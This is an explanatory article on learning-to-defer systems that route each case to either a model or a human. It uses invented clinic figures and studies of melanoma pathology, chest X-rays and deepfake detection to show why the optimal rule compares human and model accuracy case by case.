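# Deferring to humans whose accuracy varies from case to case

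## Deferral rules and the terms used to describe them

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. For example, an online platform may use an algorithm to filter out posts that plainly break the rules and have human moderators screen the rest. The *deferral rule*, which some authors call a rejector or a router, is the function that determines whether the model or the human answers each case. *Learning to defer* means training such a rule, often together with the model, on data that include human answers.

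The optimal deferral rule compares the human and the model on each case. *Uncertainty-only deferral* considers only the model, handing over the cases on which it is least confident. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, uses a medical example to show how this can go wrong. A model screens patients for melanoma, a skin cancer that is usually dark, and can refer any patient to a doctor for extra tests. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so it refers every patient with a lesion that might be one. But suppose the doctor is even less accurate on those lesions. Patients would then do better if the model answered despite its low confidence. Conversely, if the doctor knows some illness very well, the model should hand over those cases even when it is fairly confident.

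*Expert-Level Diagnosis of Nonpigmented Skin Cancer by Combined Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared physicians with a neural network on skin cancers without pigment, a group that includes much more than melanoma. The network named the correct diagnosis in 37.6% of cases and the physicians in 33.5%. The experts among them scored 40.0% to the network's 37.3%, though a difference that small could be chance. The network and the physicians were both wrong most of the time, and it is not obvious that handing over a case would help unless one knows which doctor will take it.

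### The pipeline

A case enters the system as a set of features, x, such as a photograph of the lesion and the patient's age. The model computes a prediction, usually with a probability. The deferral rule takes the same features, and in some designs the model's probability, and returns 0 or 1. If it returns 0, the system outputs the model's prediction. If it returns 1, the person examines the case, with any further information they have, and the system outputs their answer.

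The system outputs either the model's prediction or the decision-maker's, without averaging or merging them. In the notation of Madras and colleagues, the output is (1 − s)·Ŷ_M + s·Ŷ_D, where s is the rule's choice, 0 or 1, Ŷ_M is the model's prediction and Ŷ_D is the decision-maker's. The order of the early steps can vary. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the rule acts first and then only the chosen party predicts. In either order, the rule chooses before the person answers, so it must rely on an estimate of how likely that person is to be right. The score that matters is the whole pipeline's, so a doctor's mistake on a deferred case counts as much as a mistake by the model. The definition in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) also allows the system to defer to a better machine-learning model instead of a person.

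Under deferral, a learned rule settles who decides, whereas a judge who reads a risk score before a bail hearing is getting advice and may accept or ignore it. Mozannar and Sontag describe advice as the reverse of their own setting, because the expert accepts or rejects the classifier's decision. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies a variant in which the human decides every case and the policy only selects what information the human sees. Designers of a deferral system need to measure how accurate people are when they work alone. For an advice system, they need to measure how accurate people are after seeing the model's output, which depends partly on how often people follow it when it is wrong.

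### The basic quantities

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the terms. A clinic sees 1,000 lesions, and the accuracy of its model and its doctor on each type has been measured. We also assume that the model's stated confidence in each row equals its accuracy there.

| Region | Lesions | Model accuracy, M(x) | Human accuracy, H(x) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented, on palms or soles | 100 | 0.78 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
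| Pigmented, elsewhere | 700 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Non-pigmented | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

A *region* is a set of inputs that staff or software can recognise before the decision. Each row of the table is a region, since anyone can see whether a lesion has pigment and where it is on the body. The lesions a doctor will misdiagnose do not form a region, because nobody can identify them in advance. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes how a function that selects between two predictors divides the space of inputs into "regions of competence", the parts where each predictor performs better.

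*Human accuracy at x*, written H(x), is the probability that the human's answer is correct given the features x available to the deferral rule. *Model accuracy at x*, M(x), is the same probability for the model's answer. The *accuracy gap* is H(x) minus M(x), the expected gain from deferring a case at x. For a non-pigmented lesion in the clinic, H(x) is 0.55 and M(x) is 0.65, so the gap is −0.10 and sending all 200 such lesions to the doctor loses 20 correct diagnoses. Sending the doctor all 100 lesions on palms and soles gains 12.

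*Coverage* is the share of cases that the model decides itself. Uncertainty-only deferral at 80% coverage sends the 200 non-pigmented lesions to the doctor, and the clinic gets 853 diagnoses right, compared with 873 for the model alone. If only the lesions on palms and soles go to the doctor, coverage rises to 90% and the number of correct diagnoses to 885. The doctor alone would get 830 right, so this arrangement is more accurate than either the doctor or the model alone, which researchers call *complementarity*.

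*Side information* is information about a case that the human has and the model lacks, such as a blood test result that never reaches the software. Madras and colleagues simulated this using records of criminal defendants. Their model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. A second neural network played the human decision-maker and received one extra fact, whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. This settled the answer for defendants who had and added nothing for the rest. The simulated human made errors on 24% of cases, compared with 29% for a baseline model. But the deferral rule doesn't receive the extra fact, so it can't be used to identify the defendants for whom that fact settles the answer. H(x) is therefore an average over everyone with the same visible features, whether the human knows a great deal about them or nothing special.

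*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities of being correct and observed frequencies. If a model reports 80% confidence on a thousand lesions and is right about 800 of them, it is calibrated at that level. An overconfident model will keep cases that it should hand over. Human confidence can be checked the same way. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, collected 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals, together with the local dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5. At a confidence of 5, the dermatologist's diagnosis matched an expert panel's in 111 of 136 cases, or 82%. The share was 75% at a confidence of 4, 59% at 3, and 4 out of 14 cases at 1. Figures like these can be used to convert a confidence rating into a probability of being correct.

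### Three kinds of variation

Some people are more accurate than others, and each person does better on some inputs than on others. A person may also give different answers to the same input on different days. A deferral system has to treat these three kinds of variation differently, and data on all three are available from the diagnosis of skin lesions.

*Variation between people* is clearest when several people judge the same material. In a study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience reviewed the same 792 lesions. One diagnosed non-invasive melanoma, the earliest stage of the disease, in 4.7% of the lesions (about 37), and another did so in 18.6% (about 147). Differences in caseload cannot explain this gap. Where people differ in this way, a system with several of them available can gain by choosing which of them to defer to.

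*Variation between inputs* is the kind of variation that a deferral rule can use even when only one person is available. All eight pathologists agreed on 63.8% of the harmless moles in the sample but on only 13.7% of the non-invasive melanomas. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and the "true" labels came from the panel's own votes, but when eight people split over one diagnosis, some of them must be wrong. The larger difficulty is that a deferral rule can't select cases by diagnosis, because the diagnosis is unknown when the case arrives. The rule needs a substitute that is visible at that point, and in these data the location on the body is a partial one. Of the 131 lesions on the face, scalp or neck, 35 (about 27%) were non-invasive melanomas, compared with 6% of all the others.

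*Random inconsistency* means disagreeing with oneself about the same case. In the American study that *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* draws on, each pathologist read one set of 48 slides twice, at least eight months apart. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports the result for 187 pathologists, who agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with one another 55% of the time. Pathologists are more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, they judged on two days whether the level of a protein in a tumour sample was above a set cutoff. Over 4,441 pairs of readings, they gave the same answer both times in 95.9% of cases with a cutoff of 1%, and in 91.4% with a cutoff of 50%.

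Figures like these limit how accurate humans can be. If a pathologist gives two different diagnoses for one slide, at least one of them is wrong. Self-agreement of 67% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 16.5%, whatever the correct diagnoses were. A deferral rule cannot predict which reading will be wrong, so it can only account for the inconsistency through a lower value of H(x).

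A deferral rule can, however, make use of inconsistency that is concentrated in one group of cases. Madras and colleagues also simulated this, flipping each of their artificial decision-maker's decisions on defendants below the average age with a probability of 30%. Flipping decisions at that rate would lower an accuracy of 76% to about 60%. The simulated human was now less accurate overall than the model, but the best learned combinations still outperformed both. At every rate of deferral, the learned rule was more accurate than a rule trained without reference to the human, because it deferred on more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. A real judge's errors are unlikely to divide so neatly at one age, so the experiment shows that the method can find such a pattern but not how common such patterns are.

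### From a fixed cost to the human's own error

Engineers built machines that could decline to answer long before anyone modelled the person who would answer instead. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out a statistical rule that let machines reading printed characters on cheques reject ambiguous ones. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *General Character Recognition Issues*, lists this as the first use of rejection in classification. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Later work on *selective prediction* replaced the penalty for rejecting with a target, either the highest coverage for a given error rate or the lowest error rate for a given coverage. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) dates selective classification with deep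 networks to 2017. In a paper published in 2018, Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the human's own error. Two years later Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training objective that provably yields the best possible rule when minimised. Researchers now either train the model and the rule together or fit a rule to an existing model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) fits a rule to an existing large language model, with a limited supply of human experts.

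Chow's rule assigns costs to a correct answer, an error and a rejection. These can be rescaled so that a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs t. The machine answers if its most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − t, and otherwise it rejects. With t = 0.2, the value used in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, so the machine answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. With two classes, t has to be below 0.5, because guessing at random costs 0.5 on average. Chow's rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection", but the calculation represented the inspector only through t, which was the same for every character. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the literature typically kept the assumption of a constant rejection cost, even though the cost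 may vary in reality.

Learning to defer changes only that term. The older objective adds a constant loss for each rejection, while the new one adds the human's error on the case in question and, if the designer wishes, an amount for the human's time. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case. In the invented clinic the loss varies, but the doctor misdiagnoses 17% of lesions overall, so with 0.03 added for the doctor's time, the average loss from a handover is 0.20. With t at 0.2, Chow's rule sends the doctor every lesion on which the model's confidence is below 0.8, which means all the non-pigmented lesions and all those on palms and soles. The clinic then gets 865 diagnoses right, eight fewer than the model would alone. The doctor misdiagnoses 45% of the non-pigmented lesions, so the average loss from handing one over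 is 0.48, while the model's error rate on them is only 0.35.

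## How human accuracy differs from one kind of case to another

The doctor in the invented clinic was much less accurate on non-pigmented lesions than on pigmented ones. Real people's accuracy varies by as much, although the model's accuracy often drops on the same cases.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes. CIFAR-10H extends it with fifty labels from online workers for each of the 10,000 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average worker by drawing labels at random from these, and counted a label as correct if it matched the one in the original dataset. The simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time overall, 97.8% on horses and 91.0% on cats, so the error rate on cats was about four times that on horses. A deferral rule doesn't know an image's true class and could use the model's first guess instead, but the model may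 also misclassify a small, blurred cat.

### Chest X-rays

In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician, who had ten years' experience, on the chest X-rays of 920 patients at a Turkish hospital. For each X-ray, both answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Every patient also had a CT scan within four hours of the X-ray, and radiologists' reports on those scans supplied the correct answers. The physician saw only the X-ray, without the patient's history or the AI's output.

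| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Share the physician found | Share the AI found | Physician's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area) | 249 | 76.3% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 90.3% | −7.1 |
| Consolidation or infiltration (filled air spaces) | 249 | 67.5% | 74.7% | 83.8% | 89.2% | −5.4 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 217 | 71.4% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | −5.7 |
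| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 153 | 55.6% | 58.2% | 85.1% | 89.9% | −4.8 |
| Rib fracture | 101 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 96.5% | −4.2 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) | 100 | 54.0% | 58.0% | 83.5% | 91.6% | −8.2 |
| Nodule or mass | 98 | 32.7% | 63.3% | 90.1% | 94.9% | −4.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 65 | 50.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 99.1% | −5.1 |

The physician found three-quarters of the opacities but only a third of the nodules and masses. The eight questions rank very differently by accuracy, which also counts the patients without the finding. The physician missed half of the pneumothoraces and still scored 94.0%, because so few patients had one that always answering "no" would have scored 92.9%. On oedema, the physician scored 83.5%, less than the 89.1% for always answering "no", because the physician reported oedema in 106 patients who didn't have it and only 54 who did.

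The AI was more accurate on all eight questions, so a rule that went by the question alone would never defer to this physician. A rule could also use the AI's answer, which is available before the handover. In Damar and Yaman's counts, only one combination of question and AI answer favours the physician. When the AI reported oedema, it was right in 58 of 93 cases and the physician in 62, a difference that could easily be chance. The physician did catch findings that the AI missed, including 38 of the 153 cases of atelectasis, but the counts give no way to identify those cases in advance. Using other X-rays, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) did find a group of patients, identifiable in advance, on whom people were more accurate than the algorithms.

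In a larger experiment, too, whether humans or the AI did better depended on the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The reference standard counted a disease as present if the probabilities given by five chest specialists averaged above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The radiologists' decisions on whether to treat or follow up matched the standard 73% of the time. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it. But when the AI was unsure, giving a probability in the middle of the range, the radiologists came closer to the standard than it did. Uncertainty-only deferral would therefore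 have picked roughly the right cases here.

### Faked images and videos

Outside medicine, the clearest example of people being more accurate than programs on one kind of case and less accurate on another is the detection of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered pictures and videos of people. *Is this real?* (2026), by the psychologist Natalie Ebner and colleagues, compares people and algorithms on both formats. In the first part, as described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 2,200 people and two algorithms rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). People did no better than chance, while programs reached up to 97% on the still pictures, according to the University of Florida (2026), whose researchers ran the study. On videos, the programs fell to chance level and people were right about two-thirds of the time. The accuracy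 gap, human minus program, is therefore roughly −0.47 for pictures, taking the best program, and +0.17 for videos. Software can tell a picture from a video before anyone judges it, so a deferral rule could use the format to decide when to defer to people.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found that people also did better than machines on video. It compared 200 people with 95 deepfake detectors on a standard set of videos and a new set of everyday activities filmed with mobile phones.

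On still portraits, machines can outperform people even when people do well. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses data on 1,667 people who each judged 20 portraits. They recognised 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the AI-generated ones, far above the chance-level results in Ebner's study. The newest models that accept both images and text were even more accurate. Because human accuracy differed so much between two such similar tasks, an estimate of H(x) from one study may not apply to other pictures and participants.

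In the same data, people spotted 88.9% of the portraits made with Google's Imagen 3 but 80.4% of those made with ChatGPT-4o. A deferral rule could not easily use this difference, because pictures don't usually come labeled with the name of the program that made them.

Accuracy can vary much more between individual images than between whole categories. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants were right about 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs. Before the researchers excluded some participants for low accuracy, accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99% for the generated ones and from 28% to 92% for the real ones. Some generated images had obvious flaws that almost everyone noticed. Real photographs rarely contain anything that proves they are real, which keeps accuracy on them below 100%.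 Guessing would give about 50%, so when only 32% of answers were right, something in the image was misleading most people.

### Causes of the variation

Side information that the model doesn't see raises only the human's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia; without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Their AI saw only the image. When the researchers also gave radiologists the patient's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference standard shrank by 4%. Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions instead produced no average gain.

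Alur and colleagues offer a way to recognise side information. If a physician can tell a sick patient from a healthy one when their X-rays are identical, the physician must know something that the X-rays don't contain. When the X-rays differ, a physician's advantage over a model is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn a pattern in the images. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate both possibilities with an invented population on which the expert is always right. In one cluster of cases, a model with enough capacity and data could learn the complicated boundary between the two classes and match the expert. In the other, the visible features do not separate the classes at all, so a model would need the expert's extra information to do so.

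In Damar and Yaman's study, the physician detected 33% to 54% of cases of each of the four rarer findings (65 to 101 patients each) and 56% to 76% of cases of each of the four more common ones. The AI showed no such pattern, and it did best on pneumothorax, the rarest finding. This fits the idea that people get too little practice at what they rarely see. A model trained on a typical clinic's records would have the same problem, but its developer can collect rare cases from many hospitals. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one physician and eight findings. Nodules and fractures may also be harder to see because they are small.

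Some errors come from a tendency to favour one answer. The people in Ebner's study tended to judge faces to be real, which made them less accurate on the fakes, whereas the stronger algorithm had no such bias. Favouring one answer can also be deliberate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment acted as if a false alarm were about half as bad as a missed disease. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above about 33%. At a probability of 40%, that recommendation is sensible but will still count as an error six times out of ten. A model that answers "yes" only above 50% will score better on such cases even if it detects nothing that the radiologist missed. Part of the variation in measured accuracy may therefore reflect caution rather than skill.

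Ambiguity lowers the accuracy of both humans and AI. Damar and Yaman's physician and AI both missed 22 of the 98 nodules and masses and 21 of the 100 cases of oedema, but only one of the 65 pneumothoraces. Deferring a case that both would get wrong takes up the human's time without improving the result. But a case may be harder for one than for the other, and fatigue affects only the human. The radiologists were better than the AI when the AI was unsure, and the University of Florida suggests that people noticed oddities of movement, expression and timing in fake videos that the algorithms interpreted poorly.

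### Small samples and human-made reference labels

Even if all these figures are correct, human accuracy may not vary much. If researchers divide a few hundred answers into enough categories, some categories will look hard by chance.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10H result. Each class has 1,000 test images, and even with a single label per image, the best and worst of ten equally easy classes would typically differ by only about two percentage points. The difference between horses and cats is almost seven points. The chest X-ray results are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the physician's detection rate runs from 24% to 42% for nodules and masses and from 71% to 81% for opacities, so those two clearly differ. For pneumothorax it runs from 39% to 63%, which overlaps with the interval for nodules and masses. After Damar and Yaman corrected for eight comparisons,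 the AI's higher detection rate remained statistically significant for only three findings: pneumothorax, nodules or masses, and rib fractures. Its higher overall accuracy remained significant for all eight.

The reference labels are a more serious worry, because in many studies other people supplied them. Suppose that a reader is right with probability a and the reference label is wrong with probability e, independently of the reader. On a yes-or-no question, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

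a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

A reader who is right 95% of the time on every kind of case will seem to be 93% accurate where 2% of the labels are wrong, and 82% accurate where 15% are. Wrong labels can therefore make constant accuracy look variable. They distort the comparison between the reader and the model less. If both the reader's errors and the model's are independent of the label errors, the measured accuracy gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the gap shrinks but still favors whichever of the two is more accurate.

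The weak point in this argument is its assumption that radiologists' errors are independent of the errors of the specialists who set the standard. Radiologists share their training, so an image that misleads a radiologist may also mislead the specialists, and the radiologist's mistake then counts as correct. A model trained on labels from similar specialists could benefit in the same way. The specialists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also saw the patients' clinical histories. If a history led both the specialists and a participating radiologist to the same wrong answer, it would look like useful side information.

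Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other standards. They replaced the specialists' opinion with that of the other participants, used the average probability without a cutoff, lowered the cutoff to 30%, and kept only the cases on which the specialists clearly leaned one way. The main effects of the AI's predictions and the clinical histories kept the same pattern. Borderline cases are therefore unlikely to have produced these effects, but all of these standards still consist of radiologists' opinions.

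Repeated readings also help show whether differences in accuracy come from who happened to read which case. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases four times, at least two weeks apart, each time with a different combination of X-ray, AI prediction and clinical history. Because the readers and patients stayed the same, neither could explain a change in accuracy. Memory doesn't seem to have interfered much, because the radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when they could see it but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. Repetition can also expose careless slips, as it did with the pathologists who often contradicted their own earlier diagnoses, but it can't expose an error that a reader makes every time.

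Only a source of truth independent of the readers can do that, and CT comes close. But in Damar and Yaman's study, radiologists wrote the CT reports, and the researchers counted findings described as "possible" as present. Some findings that show up on CT are also invisible on an X-ray, so the physician may have missed things that nobody could have seen. The AI found 31 of the 32 cases of pneumothorax that the physician missed, with only two false alarms among 855 patients without one, so nearly all of the 32 must have left some trace on the X-ray. It is unclear whether the 22 nodules and masses that both missed did too.

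The study also included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan, and those doctors could see the AI's output at the time. If the AI's alerts prompted some of the scans, the sample over-represents findings that the AI caught, which would make the AI look better than it is.

Biopsies and later outcomes raise a similar selection problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends partly on the radiologist's recommendation. Only imaging, surgery or autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. The deepfake studies avoid this problem because the researchers know which items are fake without asking anyone to judge them. Labelling errors therefore cannot explain why people did worse than the algorithms on pictures and better on videos.

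## The optimal rule compares human and model on each case

An obvious policy for detecting deepfakes is to send videos to people and pictures to programs. A result by Mozannar and Sontag implies that no deferral rule based only on format can do better. Whatever features a rule uses, it should compare the human's accuracy with the model's on cases that share those features and choose whichever is more accurate.

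### Deriving the rule

The quantity to minimise is the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong. For a classifier h and a deferral rule r, Mozannar and Sontag write it as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here y is the correct answer, m is the human's answer and E is the average over all cases. The symbol 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Since r(x) is either 0 or 1, the formula counts only the model's error when the model answers and only the human's error when the human does. Researchers call the whole expression the system's 0-1 loss.

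Now take all the cases that share the features x. If the rule keeps them, the model gets a fraction 1 − M(x) of them wrong. If the rule defers them, the human gets a fraction 1 − H(x) wrong. The choice made for these cases has no effect on the loss from any others, so the best rule overall makes the better choice at every x:

r*(x) = 1 if H(x) ≥ M(x), and r*(x) = 0 otherwise.

When H(x) and M(x) are equal, both choices give the same accuracy. The best classifier predicts the most probable class given x, and M(x) is then the probability of that class. This is Proposition 2 in the paper, which puts no limit on how complex the classifier and the rule may be. Real models have limited capacity and data, so it can be worthwhile to train them around the human's strengths, using a surrogate loss in place of the 0-1 loss.

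So far, asking the human costs nothing. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a cost c(x) for each handover, which changes the condition for deferring to

H(x) − M(x) ≥ c(x).

The unit of cost is one error. Setting c at 0.05 means that the designer would accept one extra error to save 20 handovers.

Their general formula can also weight some errors more heavily than others. Suppose that on 100 X-rays an AI misses six diseases and raises four false alarms, while a radiologist misses two diseases and raises ten false alarms. The radiologist makes 12 errors and the AI makes ten. But if a missed disease counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.5, about the ratio in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologist's errors total 7 and the AI's total 8, so a hospital that uses those weights should defer to the radiologist.

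### Side information is already in the average

Let z stand for the human's side information about a case, and H(x, z) for the human's accuracy on cases with a given x and z. By the law of total probability,

H(x) = Σ P(z | x) · H(x, z),

where the sum runs over all the values that z can take. Any benefit from side information is therefore already in H(x), and the designer doesn't have to know what z is. Checking the human's answers on a sample of cases that look alike to the rule gives the right average automatically.

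The average H(x) can hide differences in the doctor's accuracy among patients who look alike to the rule. Suppose there are 200 such patients. For 40 of them, the doctor remembers an earlier test result and is right 95% of the time. For the other 160, the doctor is right 45% of the time. The doctor would diagnose 38 + 72 = 110 of the 200 correctly, so H(x) is 0.55. If the model is right about 65% of the patients in each group, the rule should leave all 200 to the model. Among the 40, the model then gets 26 right, 12 fewer than the doctor would.

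To recover those 12, the rule must distinguish the 40 patients from the rest. A field in the record showing that an earlier test exists would be enough, even without the test result, because the field would become part of x and split the region in two.

### Four regions and 1,000 cases

The next example also uses invented figures, and those 200 patients are its region C. In each region, the model's stated confidence equals its accuracy.

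| Region | Cases | Model accuracy, M(x) | Human accuracy, H(x) | Accuracy gap | Correct if the model answers | Correct if the human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 380 | 360 |
| B | 300 | 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 | 240 | 276 |
| C | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 130 | 110 |
| D | 100 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | 70 | 85 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.820 | 0.831 | +0.011 | 820 | 831 |

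A rule that compared only the overall averages would defer every case to the human and get 83.1% right. The optimal rule defers only regions B and D, where the gap is positive, and gets 87.1% right. It gets 51 more cases right than the model alone, which is the number of cases times the gap, summed over the deferred regions: 300 × 0.12 + 100 × 0.15 = 51.

Uncertainty-only deferral has to hand over the regions in order of the model's confidence, starting with C.

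| Regions deferred | Cases deferred | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 820 |
| C | 200 | 800 |
| C and D | 300 | 815 |
| B, C and D | 600 | 851 |
| All | 1,000 | 831 |
| B and D (optimal rule) | 400 | 871 |

Deferring the 300 least confident cases gives 81.5% accuracy. That is worse than never deferring, and even worse than deferring 300 cases at random, which would average about 82.3%. The best confidence threshold reaches 85.1%, but to include region B it must also hand over region C, which loses 20 correct answers. If each handover counts as 0.06 of an error, the optimal rule's 871 correct answers fall to a net 847, and the best threshold's 851 fall to 815, which is less than the model achieves alone. A designer limited to confidence thresholds would therefore conclude that the human was not worth asking.

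A human who is much less accurate than the model overall can still be useful. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed at random on the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 55%. Their classifier alone scored 90.5%. A rule that compared an estimate of the expert's accuracy with the classifier's confidence raised the system's accuracy to 92.5%. Another rule ignored the classifier's confidence and deferred whenever it predicted that an image belonged to one of the expert's five classes. It reached only 90.6%.

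In the four-region example, the optimal rule still gets 129 cases wrong, and on some of those the party it didn't choose might have been right. An *oracle router* is an imaginary rule that picks a correct answer whenever the human or the model has one. If their errors are independent within each region, an oracle router would get about 957 cases right. If their errors overlap as much as possible, it would get 871, the same as the optimal rule. The oracle router's score is an upper limit that a real rule may be unable to approach, because it depends on knowing who is right in each case.

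### When the model's uncertainty is enough

Madras and colleagues' proof that Chow's fixed penalty is equivalent to learning to defer when the human's loss is constant takes a single substitution. Let s be 1 for a case that the system hands over and 0 for one that it keeps. The two objectives, each summed over all cases, are

rejection: (1 − s) · model's loss + s · γ_reject

deferral: (1 − s) · model's loss + s · (human's loss + γ_defer),

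where γ_reject is the fixed penalty for a rejection and γ_defer is any extra charge for the human's time. If the human's loss is the same number α on every case, the deferral objective turns into the rejection objective with γ_reject = α + γ_defer. The same model and the same rule then minimise both.

Taken literally, this condition is very strict. A human's answer to a single case is either right or wrong, so the 0-1 loss is constant only for someone who is always right or always wrong. It is enough for H(x) to have the same value h everywhere. The optimal rule then defers whenever M(x) is at most h − c, which is Chow's rule with t = 1 − h + c. In the four-region example, a designer who knew only that the human was right 83.1% of the time would defer B, C and D and expect about 879 correct answers, but the actual number would be 851.

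Uncertainty-only deferral can work even when human accuracy varies. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied *cascades*, in which a small model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. They arrived at the same optimal rule, since the derivation above doesn't require the second party to be human. They also proved that deferring by confidence matches this rule at every rate of deferral if M(x) and M(x) − H(x) put the cases in the same order. The four regions are far from meeting this condition. From lowest to highest, M(x) gives the order C, D, B, A, while M(x) − H(x) gives D, B, A, C.

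The condition can hold even if people do worse on the cases that are hard for the model, as long as their accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. Suppose that H(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 · M(x). The human is then right 74% of the time where the model is right 60% of the time, and 88% of the time where the model is right 95% of the time. The optimal rule defers every case on which the model's confidence is below about 83%. The radiologists who did better than the AI when it was unsure seem to have been in roughly this situation.

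Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition breaks down. In one, the second model was a specialist. The first model was trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes 119 classes of dog. The second was trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When that share was 100%, uncertainty-only deferral did about as well as a rule that also used the second model's confidence. When the share was only 4% or 2%, uncertainty-only deferral kept sending the second model non-dog pictures, which it classified poorly, and the rule that used both models' confidence did much better.

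In another test, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, which has more classes than CIFAR-10. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, but uncertainty-only deferral still sent those images to the second model, with no benefit. The lung nodules that both the physician and the AI missed in Damar and Yaman's study may be a similar case. In the last test, they trained both models on 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the smaller model's confidence did not fully reflect that advantage.

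Using the second model's confidence requires running that model on every case, and consulting a human on every case would defeat the purpose of deferral. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to predict, from the first model's probabilities alone, whether the second model would do better. This network outperformed uncertainty-only deferral in all three situations, but it was not always reliable. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network did well on its training data but poorly on new images. If nothing in x predicts the second party's errors, the best estimate of its accuracy on any case is its average accuracy, and the learned rule becomes uncertainty-only deferral.

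### A good confidence score can be a poor guide to deferral

Developers often judge a confidence score by how well it separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula that shows why this is not enough. Take the improvement over deferring the same number of cases at random, and average it over all rates of deferral from 0 to 100%. For two parties, it equals

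M(1 − M)(A_M − ½) − H(1 − H)(A_H − ½),

where M and H are now the overall accuracies of the model and the human. A_M is the AUROC of the model's confidence for the model's own answers, and A_H is the AUROC of the same confidence score for the human's answers. If the model is unsure about the same cases that the human gets wrong, the second term cancels much of the first.

This happens in the four-region example, where the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting whether its own answers are correct and 0.71 for predicting whether the human's are. Ranking cases by confidence therefore beats random deferral by only about 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 2.6 for ranking them by the accuracy gap.

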